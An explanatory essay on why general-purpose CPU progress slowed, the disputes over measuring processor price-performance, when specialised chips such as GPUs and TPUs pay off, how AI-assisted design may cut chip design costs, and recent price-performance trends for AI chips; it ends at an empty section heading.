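# Uneven progress in computing hardware and what it means for AI

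## Why did ordinary processors stop improving so fast?

A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. From the 1970s until the early 2000s, almost all software ran on general-purpose processors. Manufacturers made these faster and cheaper every year, so spreadsheets, weather models and video games all sped up together. General-purpose processors still improve, but more slowly, and money and design effort have moved to chips for particular kinds of work, above all artificial intelligence (AI). *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes a division into a "fast lane" of applications that get powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" of applications that stay on general-purpose ones.

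### Kinds of processor

The central processing unit, or CPU, is a general-purpose processor, a chip that runs any program reasonably well. A laptop's CPU can run a web browser, a tax form and a chess game in the same minute. The first commercial single-chip processor of this kind, Intel's 4004 of 1971, began as a request for a specialised chip. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a new chip maker, for a chip that would only run a calculator. Intel instead built a programmable chip and left the calculator's functions to software.

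A graphics processing unit, or GPU, lacks some of that generality. To draw one frame of a video game, a computer must calculate the colour of millions of pixels, using much the same arithmetic for each, and few of the results depend on one another. A GPU therefore has thousands of small calculating units that work at the same time. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server CPU with the P100, a GPU from Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips. The CPU performed 28 calculations in parallel at 2.6 to 3.5 gigahertz (billions of clock ticks per second), while the GPU performed 3,584 at 1.1 gigahertz. Those counts somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, since a CPU core can also apply one instruction to several numbers at once. The GPU could move nearly ten times as much data to and from memory each second, but it waited 80 clock ticks for data from its nearest store, against 5 to 12 for the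 CPU. A program runs badly on a GPU if every step depends on the one before.

A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), has circuits for only one task. Bitcoin miners, for example, repeat one fixed calculation. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that chips built for that calculation are so much more efficient that mining without them is no longer profitable.

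Engineers measure a chip's speed at numerical work in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is a single operation on non-integer numbers, such as multiplying a price of 2.50 by 1.2 to add tax. A laptop can perform many billions per second. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. If this year's $300 chip does the same work per second as last year's $600 chip, price-performance has doubled.

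### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches that form circuits for adding, comparing and storing numbers. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. This prediction, known as Moore's law, concerns only the number of transistors, though people often take it to mean that computers double in speed every two years.

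The benefit of extra transistors depends on how the designer uses them. The designer can add another core (a complete processing unit with its own stream of instructions), enlarge the cache (a small store of data beside the cores), or add circuits for a single job, such as decoding video. A second core halves a program's running time only if the programmer can split the work in two. A larger cache mainly helps programs that had been waiting for data.

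The law did have a direct link to cost. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, sets it out as an identity:

cost per transistor = (cost of processing a unit area of good silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or "node", cut the smallest feature on a chip to about 0.7 of its former length, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The manufacturing cost per unit area of silicon stayed nearly constant over long periods because manufacturers moved from time to time to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they make chips. The cost of a transistor therefore halved with each node. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived every three years, so the cost fell by 21% a year. Nodes then began to arrive every two years, and the annual fall increased to almost 30%.

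Speed came from a separate regularity, Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a switching transistor draws is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its old length, capacitance also falls to 0.7, the designer can lower the voltage to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half of what it was. Its area has also halved, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off no more heat than before. The chip runs about 40% faster, so existing programs sped up without anyone rewriting them.

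This stopped around 2005. Below a certain voltage a transistor no longer switches off cleanly and leaks current, so designers could not keep lowering the voltage. With V fixed, the product becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4. Each transistor then draws about as much power as before in half the space, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Clock rates, which had grown for decades, therefore levelled off at around 4 gigahertz. Even at an unchanged clock rate, the heat per square millimetre rises by 40%, which is why a chip with many cores often cannot run all of them at top speed at once.

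Moore's law continued for about ten years after Dennard scaling ended. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel took an average of 1.9 years to shrink its features by 30% in both 1994–2004 and 2004–2014. A shortage of transistors therefore cannot have caused the first and larger slowdown in processor improvement. Intel was still adding transistors as fast as before, but it could no longer use them to raise clock speeds.

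Progress in making transistors cheaper weakened later. Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node in 2014 but delayed the next until late 2019, a gap of about five years instead of the usual two. The industry had also expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers, which would have lowered processing costs again, but had not done so by 2017. Thompson and Spanuth report that Samsung, one of the few companies still making the most advanced chips, believed the cost per transistor was now rising. Intel's own figures showed it still falling. Even if Intel's figures are right, the longer wait between nodes slows the yearly decline.

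### How much the speed of CPUs slowed

CPU speed is usually measured with test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its SPECint suite times programs that work mainly with whole numbers, as most office and business software does. Thompson and Spanuth, drawing on the standard textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, put growth at 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22% a year afterwards. Over 20 years, the earlier rate would make a CPU more than 4,000 times as fast, and the later rate about 53 times as fast.

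Chip makers responded to the heat problem by adding more cores, and since then one has had to distinguish how fast a CPU finishes a single program from how much work it completes in total. Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a single program. If a share p of the program can run in parallel, n cores speed it up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n). A program that is 90% parallel runs about 4.7 times as fast on eight cores, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

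SPEC publishes a "speed" score for running one task at a time and a "rate" score for running several copies at once. Byrne and colleagues found that performance rose 60% a year in 1990–2000 and about 41% a year in 2000–2004. From 2004 to 2013 it rose 29% a year, even on the rate score, which favours chips with many cores because it uses them more fully.

Flamm also finds a steep drop after the late 1990s. On his figures for Intel desktop chips, the speed of a single whole-number task rose by about 58% a year in 1995–2000, 33% in 2000–2004 and 17% in 2005–2016. With several copies running at once, the annual gain in 2005–2016 was 24% to 25%. The estimates differ because the studies used different chips and different versions of the tests, but in all of them the growth rate falls by half or more between the 1990s and the years after 2005.

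### The dispute over price-performance

Speed per dollar matters more to buyers than speed alone, but the evidence on it is much less settled. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a producer price index that tries to hold quality constant, so a better chip at the same price counts as a price cut. Thompson and Spanuth conclude from this index that the performance per dollar of microprocessors grew by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and only 8% in 2008–2013.

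That reading treats the three numbers as growth rates, but their own chart labels them as yearly price declines, and Byrne and colleagues also report that the official index fell by 48% a year in 2000–2004. When a price falls by 48%, a buyer can get 1/0.52, or 1.92, times as much of the same quality for the same money. The official series therefore implies growth of about 92%, 41% and 9% a year. The correction raises the earlier figures much more than the last one, so the slowdown looks even steeper.

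The 8% itself may be wrong for a different reason. The official index uses a "matched-model" method, in which statisticians track the price of each chip model from one period to the next and average the changes. This works as long as the maker marks down old models when better ones arrive, as Intel used to do. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had its list price cut within a year. Byrne and colleagues found from Intel's price lists that this share fell to about 60% for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% for those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

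Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, then releases a successor that is 50% faster at the same price and keeps the old chip at $300. A matched-model index shows no change because neither chip's price has changed, even though the cost of a given amount of speed has fallen by a third.

To get round this, Byrne and colleagues used "hedonic" regression, a statistical method that relates the prices of different models to their quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they estimated

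ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 if the price is from the second year) + error

The coefficient d measures how much cheaper a chip with the same benchmark score became. The preferred version of the regression used only the first four quarterly prices of each model, because later list prices might omit discounts to large customers or might be genuine prices at which hardly anybody still bought. Either would distort the result. Another version used all list prices, and a third replaced the benchmark score with technical features such as clock speed, cache size and number of cores.

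| Average yearly change in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Benchmark score, early prices (preferred) | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Benchmark score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical features, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |

In the working-paper version of the study, Byrne and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell 43% a year in 2008–2013, the same period as the disputed 8% figure. On their account, these prices kept falling about as fast as before, but the official index stopped capturing the decline.

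Flamm reached the opposite conclusion. He too built a hedonic index from Intel's list prices, but included many chip features. His index fell by about 50% a year between the end of 2001 and early 2004, but by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He thinks the finding that prices kept falling at the same rate is most likely due to variables missing from the regression. He argues that a benchmark score captures, at best, what buyers want from a chip. Features also affect what the chip costs to make, and if a regression leaves them out, their effect can appear as a price change over time. He gave an invented example in which the true price fell by $10 but a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of about $75.

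His own method has a weakness in the opposite direction. It gives each chip architecture (a family of models with a common design) its own price level. When a new architecture offers more speed for the same money, the method counts much of that gain as part of the new price level rather than as a fall in price. The measured trend then comes largely from price changes in families already on sale, whose list prices Intel had stopped cutting. His index stays close to a plain matched-model index for the same years. Byrne and colleagues also object to indexes based on features, because their own version showed no improvement in chip quality between 2010 and 2013, while SPEC scores kept rising.

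The 42% average also calls for caution because one exceptional year, 2010–2011, raises it. The preferred yearly coefficients for 2009–2013 convert to falls of roughly 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%, with the slowest fall in the last year. The sample also contains only Intel desktop chips, and only about half of those had a SPEC score.

In those years, someone content with last year's speed paid 42% less, while someone who spent the same amount as last year got about 23% more speed. The second figure is the average of d divided by b for each pair of years. It is well below the 72% implied by the reciprocal of the price fall because buyers paid a steep premium for the fastest chips, with a 10% faster chip selling for about 28% more. The same calculation gives about 50% for 2000–2004, although half of that comes from the single jump of 2000–2001. These coefficients are too unstable to support a firm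 conclusion, but they suggest that even the regressions behind the "no slowdown" result contain a slowdown for buyers with a fixed budget.

Prices also reflect profit margins. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the rapid price declines of the 1990s, so part of those declines came from falling margins, which could not keep shrinking indefinitely. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against using semiconductor prices to measure technical progress, even over moderately long periods. The official price index for whole computers also began to fall more slowly, which counts against the optimistic view that their main component was still getting 40% cheaper each year. Byrne and colleagues acknowledged this puzzle, according to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors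 Provides Hope*, but thought the computer index might have measurement faults of its own.

None of this changes the finding that speed growth slowed, because that finding comes from timing programs and doesn't depend on prices. The estimate that price-performance growth fell to 8% or 9% is less certain. That figure is better treated as the low end of a wide range, which matters for any calculation that uses it as the rate at which CPUs catch up with specialised chips.

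### CPU progress since 2018

Neither side's price data go beyond 2014, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its microprocessor index in 2015. The growth rate of CPU price-performance since 2018 is therefore much less certain than the older figures. Thompson and Spanuth expected a second slowdown around 2020–2025, as Moore's law itself ended, and Intel's five-year wait for its 10-nanometre node fits this. However, Intel's delays did not hold back its competitors, who could have their chips made elsewhere.

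Total throughput has kept growing. The largest server CPU from AMD, Intel's main rival, had 32 cores in 2017 and 192 in 2024, an increase of about 29% a year. This growth rate doesn't account for the price or speed of each core. A cloud company with thousands of separate customers can keep all 192 cores busy, but a program that wasn't written to run in parallel still uses only one, so adding cores doesn't make it faster.

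## When does it pay to build a chip for one kind of work?

During the decades when CPUs dominated, engineers knew how to build specialised processors, but hardly anyone bought them outside graphics, military systems and a few other niches. Thompson and Spanuth attribute this to how fast CPUs were improving. A company could spend a year or more and tens of millions of dollars on its own chip, only for an ordinary CPU to overtake it soon afterwards. As CPU progress slowed, that risk shrank, and some specialised designs that would once have lost money became profitable.

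### The cycle behind general-purpose chips

In 1992 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described "general purpose technologies", products that many industries can use and whose sales pay for further improvements. The first computers were expensive machines for military and space programmes. Sales of these machines paid for better and cheaper chips. More industries could then afford computers, and their purchases paid for the next improvements. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories between 2008 and 2017, which it could afford because it sold hundreds of millions of processors a year.

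Electric motors could have become general-purpose, as computers did. Around 1917, a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, while Hamilton-Beach sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that a household could attach to several appliances. But motors did not become cheaper and more powerful fast enough for one design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth argue that computers stayed general-purpose mainly because their performance per dollar rose much faster than that of motors.

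The cycle can also reverse. When new CPUs are only slightly better than old ones, owners replace them less often. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four. Chipmakers then have to cover rising fixed costs with slower sales. The cost of building a leading-edge chip factory and developing its manufacturing process rose by 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, while the semiconductor market grew by about 5% a year. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016, and for a while the remaining companies could cover their costs by taking market share from those that left. Even so, Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100% in a decade. Users who switch to specialised chips shrink the CPU market further, which leaves less money for the next improvement.

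That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs, so a dollar spent on a GPU from its factories also helps pay for manufacturing technology that CPU designers can use. A shift to GPUs takes money away from CPU design and from the factories of a company like Intel that mostly makes its own chips, but not necessarily from chip manufacturing as a whole.

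### Which calculations gain most

Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suit a specialised chip: parallelism, regularity, locality and tolerance of low precision. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, have all four because they spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers.

GPUs already exploit parallelism in graphics. Matrix multiplication is also parallel, because no entry in the product depends on any other entry. Regularity means that the same steps occur in a predictable order, so the designer knows in advance which data the chip will need and when, and can leave out the circuits that a CPU uses to predict what a program will do next.

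Locality here means that the chip fetches little data from memory for each calculation. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations but has only two million input numbers, so the chip uses each one in about a thousand multiplications. A neural network also gives nearly the same answers when the chip stores its numbers with fewer bits. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less space, so the designer can fit more of them on the chip.

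The size of this speed-up is disputed. In 2017 Nvidia compared servers with two of its P100 GPUs to servers with two Intel CPUs. It reported a fivefold speed-up for a plasma-physics program, 34-fold for a program that simulates biological molecules and more than 35-fold for an image-recognition network. Researchers at Intel had objected to earlier comparisons of this kind because the CPU often ran poorly tuned software. When they tuned the CPU code carefully, the GPU was still 2.5 times as fast. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and few programmers tune their code so thoroughly, so many users probably see a speed-up somewhere between Intel's figure and Nvidia's.

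Bitcoin mining is the extreme case. A miner's chip applies a fixed scrambling function to a short block of data, changes one number in the block and tries again, until the result falls below a target. The attempts are independent and identical, and they need almost no memory. The arithmetic has to be exact, so low precision doesn't help, but the calculation has the other three properties to a degree that few other programs match. Every miner needs the same function, which hasn't changed since Bitcoin began, so a manufacturer can spread the design cost over the world market for years. The drawback is that the chip has no other use, so if mining stops being profitable, its owner can't resell it the way the owner of a GPU could sell to someone who plays video games.

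### The break-even model

A large speed-up is not enough if only a few people want the chip. To find out how many it takes, Thompson and Spanuth compare two ways of spending the same money. A user can buy one specialised chip, or a series of CPUs one after another, each faster than the last. The specialised chip wins if it performs more calculations in total over the period, which happens when

Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

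Ps is the speed of the specialised chip, and Pu is the speed of the CPU on sale at the start. λ is the yearly improvement in CPU performance per dollar, and r = ln(1 + λ) is the same rate in continuous form. T is the number of years the user could stay supplied with CPUs for the price of one specialised chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of that series of CPUs, as a multiple of the first one's speed.

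T depends on how much more the specialised chip costs:

T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

Here m is the number of years a user keeps each CPU, κ is the cost of manufacturing one chip, F is the cost of designing the specialised chip and N is the number made. In the model, both kinds of chip cost the same to manufacture and carry the same percentage markup. A CPU's share of fixed costs is assumed, based on Intel's accounts, to equal its manufacturing cost. A CPU therefore costs 2κ and a specialised chip costs κ + F/N.

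Thompson and Spanuth set m at four years and κ at $50, which is roughly Intel's yearly manufacturing cost divided by the number of processors it sold. They set F at $30 million, the price of a design on an older manufacturing process (a design on a leading-edge process cost about $80 million in 2018). They set λ to the official figures of 48% for 2000–2004 and 8% for 2008–2013.

For a chip ten times as fast as a CPU, the right-hand side of the first formula reaches ten at T = 9.2 years when λ = 48%. The specialised chip may then cost as much as 2.3 CPUs at $100 each, or about $230. Manufacturing costs $50, which leaves $180 per chip towards the design, so recovering the $30 million design cost takes about 167,000 chips. When λ = 8%, T rises to 47 years and the chip may cost about $1,174. This leaves $1,124 per chip towards the design, so about 27,000 chips are enough.

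| Speed-up over a CPU | Break-even volume, λ = 48% | Break-even volume, λ = 8% | T at λ = 48% | T at λ = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 | 17 years | 84 years |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 | 9 years | 47 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 84,000 | 3 years | 16 years |

(For the last case at 8% Thompson and Spanuth print 81,000, but their formula gives about 84,000.)

The slowdown in CPU progress most helps chips that offer modest speed-ups. At λ = 48%, a chip less than about 1.5 times as fast as a CPU could not pay off at any volume, because CPUs would overtake it even if its design cost nothing. At λ = 8%, the minimum speed-up falls to about 1.08 times.

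### Problems with the model

The values of T are unrealistic, because nobody will run a chip for 47 years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. Under the model's assumptions, new CPUs would overtake the tenfold chip after 30 years, and its owner would go on using it for another 17. The model leaves out wear, and it holds the specialised chip's speed fixed although the owner could replace it with a better one. It also leaves out interest, which could count for or against the specialised chip, because the buyer pays everything at the start but also gets the benefit early.

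Another problem is that work suited to these chips is usually parallel. Someone with $1,174 could instead buy nearly twelve CPUs and run them side by side, which would beat the chip with a tenfold speedup from the first day.

A simple repair is to give the specialised chip a fixed life of L years and to spend the same money on CPUs over those years. The user can then run T/L CPUs at a time, and the condition becomes

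Ps/Pu ≥ (T/L) × (e^(rL) − 1) / (rL)

With L = T this is the original formula. A life of six years, the top of Epoch AI's range, gives these volumes:

| Speed-up over a CPU | λ = 48% | λ = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 8,000 | 2,600 |
| 10-fold | 93,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,200,000 | 161,000 |

The figure of 27,000 still holds, largely by coincidence. The slowdown in CPUs now reduces the volume needed to justify a chip with a tenfold speed-up by a factor of about 3.5, compared with six in the original model. Slower CPU progress still makes specialisation easier, but by less than Thompson and Spanuth calculated.

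The choice of λ matters even more. With the corrected official rates, λ falls from 92% to 9%, and the original formula's break-even volume for a tenfold speed-up falls from 339,000 chips to 30,000. But economists dispute the 9% rate. Because the model holds the price of a CPU constant, the relevant estimate from the regressions by Byrne and colleagues is the one for a buyer with a fixed budget, about 23% a year, which gives 78,000 chips. Their headline price index implies 72%, which gives 257,000 and would mean that the economics had barely changed since the early 2000s.

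Slower progress also works against specialised chips in one way, because people keep their CPUs longer and each year of use costs less. If m rises from four years to six, the tenfold chip at λ = 8% needs 41,000 buyers instead of 27,000. All these figures exclude the cost of rewriting software for the new chip.

### Design costs and volumes today

The $30 million design is also out of date for leading AI chips. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process costs $725 million to develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. About $314 million of this goes on software and $154 million on verification, which means checking that the design does what it should before manufacturing. The other $257 million must cover everything else, including the masks, which are the stencils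 a factory uses to project the circuit pattern onto silicon. An advanced chip needs more than 60 masks, one for each patterned layer, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*.

The $725 million estimate is probably too high for most designs. In 2018 IBS estimated that a 5-nanometre chip would cost $542 million to design, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* argues that only two or three such chips would exist at that price. Designers also save money by reusing a great deal of existing software. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes the IBS figures as maximum costs, and gives about $40 million for a design on the older 28-nanometre process. The $725 million figure is therefore useful as a severe test of whether a specialised chip pays for itself.

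Manufacturing costs have risen as well. A 2-nanometre wafer reportedly costs $30,000 (TrendForce, *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit*, 2025). A wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest chips, so the silicon for each costs about $500, before counting defects, memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that a finished v6e, one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, custom chips for neural networks), costs about $4,100. That is apparently what Google pays its suppliers, so it includes their profit and overstates κ.

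The original formula gives these volumes for a tenfold speed-up:

| Design cost F | Manufacturing cost κ | λ = 8% | λ = 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $50 | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| $725 million | $50 | 645,000 | 1,900,000 |
| $725 million | $500 | 64,000 | 188,000 |
| $725 million | $4,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 |

A higher manufacturing cost lowers the break-even volume because the formula also raises the price of the competing CPU. The last row therefore compares the specialised chip with an $8,000 CPU, which only makes sense for large servers.

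Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.3 million v6e chips between mid-2024 and late 2025, and that Amazon's comparable chip, Trainium2, passed two million in 2024–2025. Both totals exceed every figure in the table, including the one for the highest design cost and a $50 chip. The v6e predates 2-nanometre production, so its design should have cost less than $725 million.

For Google, however, the realistic alternative to a TPU is a GPU. On Epoch AI's figures, a v6e has about 93% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which costs around $25,000. Each v6e therefore saves Google about $19,000, and 38,000 chips would repay a design cost of $725 million. The comparison rests on estimated prices and peak speeds, and the GPU may compare better on real workloads. Even if the true saving were a tenth as large, though, 380,000 chips would repay the design cost. Much of the price gap is probably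 Nvidia's profit margin. The model assumes equal markups, so it leaves out a strong reason for large buyers to design their own chips, which is to avoid paying that margin.

### What AI-assisted design could change

For a given speed-up and rate of CPU progress, the number of chips a company must sell to break even is proportional to the cost of designing the chip, F. If AI halves that cost, the company needs to sell half as many chips.

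Some of the reported savings are dramatic but cover a small part of the job. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that eight people used to spend about ten months adapting the company's standard cell library, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip, to a new manufacturing process. Nvidia's NVCell program now does the work overnight on one GPU, with results that Dally said match or beat the human designs. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, saving those 80 person-months is worth about $2 million, or 0.3% of $725 million, and Nvidia can spread the saving over every chip that uses the library.

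Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, the founders of the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, helped to create AlphaChip, a Google system that learns to arrange the components on a chip. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) reports that Google has used AlphaChip in four generations of TPU, and that investors valued the start-up at $4 billion in January 2026. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie argues that companies must be very selective when a chip takes six months to two years to design, but that a one-week design would make custom chips worthwhile for space, augmented reality or biological computing.

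In the model, with κ at $50, λ at 8% and a tenfold speed-up, such a design pays off only if it costs less than about $1.1 million for a market of 1,000 chips, or $5.6 million for a market of 5,000. Shortening the design work to a week does not by itself bring the cost that low, because masks, licensed circuits and test chips still cost money.

The savings also depend on which stages the tools cover. Ricursive's tools start after the specification, architecture, logic design and verification are complete, and run through the final checks before manufacture, according to etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*. On the IBS breakdown, they would not reduce the $468 million for software and verification, so F would fall by only 35% even if they eliminated every other cost, including masks. The company's stated aims cover the whole design process, but in January 2026 it had neither a commercial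 chip nor public benchmarks, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. It has since released a general-purpose variant of the language model behind its design platform. The scores in Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* are for coding tasks, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a finished chip.

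Other companies claim savings in the expensive stages. Architect Labs, another start-up, announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. The system also wrote the low-level software. If the claim is accurate, it addresses the largest items in the IBS estimate. But Redwood was running on a field-programmable gate array, a reprogrammable chip used to test designs, so the announcement doesn't show that the design works once manufactured as a chip. OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, is closer to production. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that AI assistance helped the company halve the usual development time, though the cost may not have fallen by as much.

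Designers may also spend the savings on more complicated chips. AMD's MI455X, an AI chip, has 320 billion transistors across 12 pieces of silicon, and SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* describes a shortage of engineers for projects of this size. Leading-edge design could therefore stay expensive while simple chips on older processes, the ones that matter for small markets, become much cheaper.

### Who is left behind

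Some work will stay on CPUs whatever happens to design costs. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of transactional databases, which record events such as card payments and bank withdrawals. Banks and shops would buy more than enough chips to cover the cost of designing one, but customers send transactions at unpredictable times, and the order can matter. Suppose an account holds $125 and two requests to withdraw $100 arrive together. A chip that checked both against the same balance would wrongly approve both. It has to finish one before checking the other, which limits the parallelism that a specialised chip could exploit. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialised chip for this work was in wide use.

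In other cases a specialised chip would help, but too few people need it. Climate modellers could in theory run more precise simulations on custom hardware, but their community is small and mostly uses standard processors. For researchers whose methods change every year, a design may become obsolete before it recovers its cost. These users would gain most from cheaper chip design.

A third group has enough demand in total but cannot organise it. Thousands of small firms might each want ten chips, but none will pay for the design. Cloud companies can solve part of this problem by building a chip and renting it out, as Google does with its TPUs. Demand that nobody knows about yet is harder to pool. Even companies with a lot of computing expertise told Thompson and Spanuth that they could not predict how much they would gain from a redesign. Users more often try existing hardware and then find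 that it helps, which is how neural networks came to run on graphics chips.

Thompson and Spanuth divide users slightly differently to judge who gains and who loses. "Always Specializers" would have bought specialised chips even if CPUs had kept improving quickly, and they benefit in the short run. "Induced Specializers" switched only because CPUs slowed down. "Left-Behinds" stay on CPUs and suffer the full effect of the slowdown. The combined short-run effect could be positive or negative. But the first group would have specialised anyway, so its gains don't result from the slowdown, and without them only losses remain.

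That result depends on the comparison. Induced Specializers are worse off than they would be if CPUs had kept improving at the old rate, which physical limits largely prevented. They switched because specialised chips served them better than the CPUs that actually exist. Specialisation only does harm if it takes money away from CPU development, and that is the weakest step in the cycle.

Thompson and Spanuth count Bitcoin miners among the Always Specializers, but miners' gains from faster chips are a poor guide to whether people are better off overall. The Bitcoin system adjusts the difficulty of the calculation so that new coins appear at a nearly constant rate. A miner who gets a faster chip before the others earns more, but once all miners have one, they share the same number of coins as before. In deep learning, by contrast, everyone can train larger networks when everyone has faster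 chips.

In the long run, Thompson and Spanuth expect fragmentation to hurt all three groups by delaying whatever replaces today's silicon chips. When nearly all software ran on similar CPUs, a new technology that could run the same programs would have had a huge market at once. Users who have rewritten their software for specialised chips would have to rewrite it again, so they would switch more slowly. Companies would then have less reason to invest in the new technology. Thompson and Spanuth do not estimate the length of the delay.

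## How much faster has AI hardware improved?

Estimates of how fast AI chips improve range from about 20% to 80% a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what is measured. An estimate may track speed per chip or speed per dollar, use one type of arithmetic or whichever type each chip does fastest, and cover the best chip on sale or the mix that companies bought. The best recent estimate is that speed per dollar grows 49% a year. If the type of arithmetic stays the same, growth is closer to a third a year, and AI chips have barely outpaced other GPUs.

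### Total Processing Performance

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Programs for neural networks long used 32 bits, and newer chips can also work with 16, 8 or 4. A chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, so its speed means little until one knows how long the numbers are. Total Processing Performance (TPP) puts all formats on one scale:

TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number

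Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second. At $26,000, a typical price in 2025, each dollar buys about 610 billion bit-operations per second.

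### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI used TPP to estimate the price-performance of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

price-performance = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and measures spending in constant 2025 dollars. The average weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending, so an excellent chip that hardly anyone buys barely affects it.

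The average dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles price-performance every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of its main estimates, now gives this as the growth rate for AI chips.

Growth was far from steady. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative the H200. The H100 did become cheaper, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024, but it was still the same chip. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's figures for each chip give these averages:

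| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Price-performance (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

The rapid growth lasted about as long as the switch to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell already accounted for most of the spending, average price-performance rose by only about 2%. From the first quarter to the last, price-performance grew 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper, at 49% a year, because most of the growth came in the middle of the series.

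Three years of data, with only one major change of hardware generation, are a short basis for a trend. The confidence interval reflects how far the twelve quarterly values scatter around the fitted line, but not whether the next generation will arrive on time or bring as large a gain.

The series also covers chips sold rather than chips in use, and it omits some designs, such as Microsoft's Maia and chips from the start-ups Groq and Cerebras. It uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so it doesn't capture later discounts for the other chips.

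### From the P100 to the GB300

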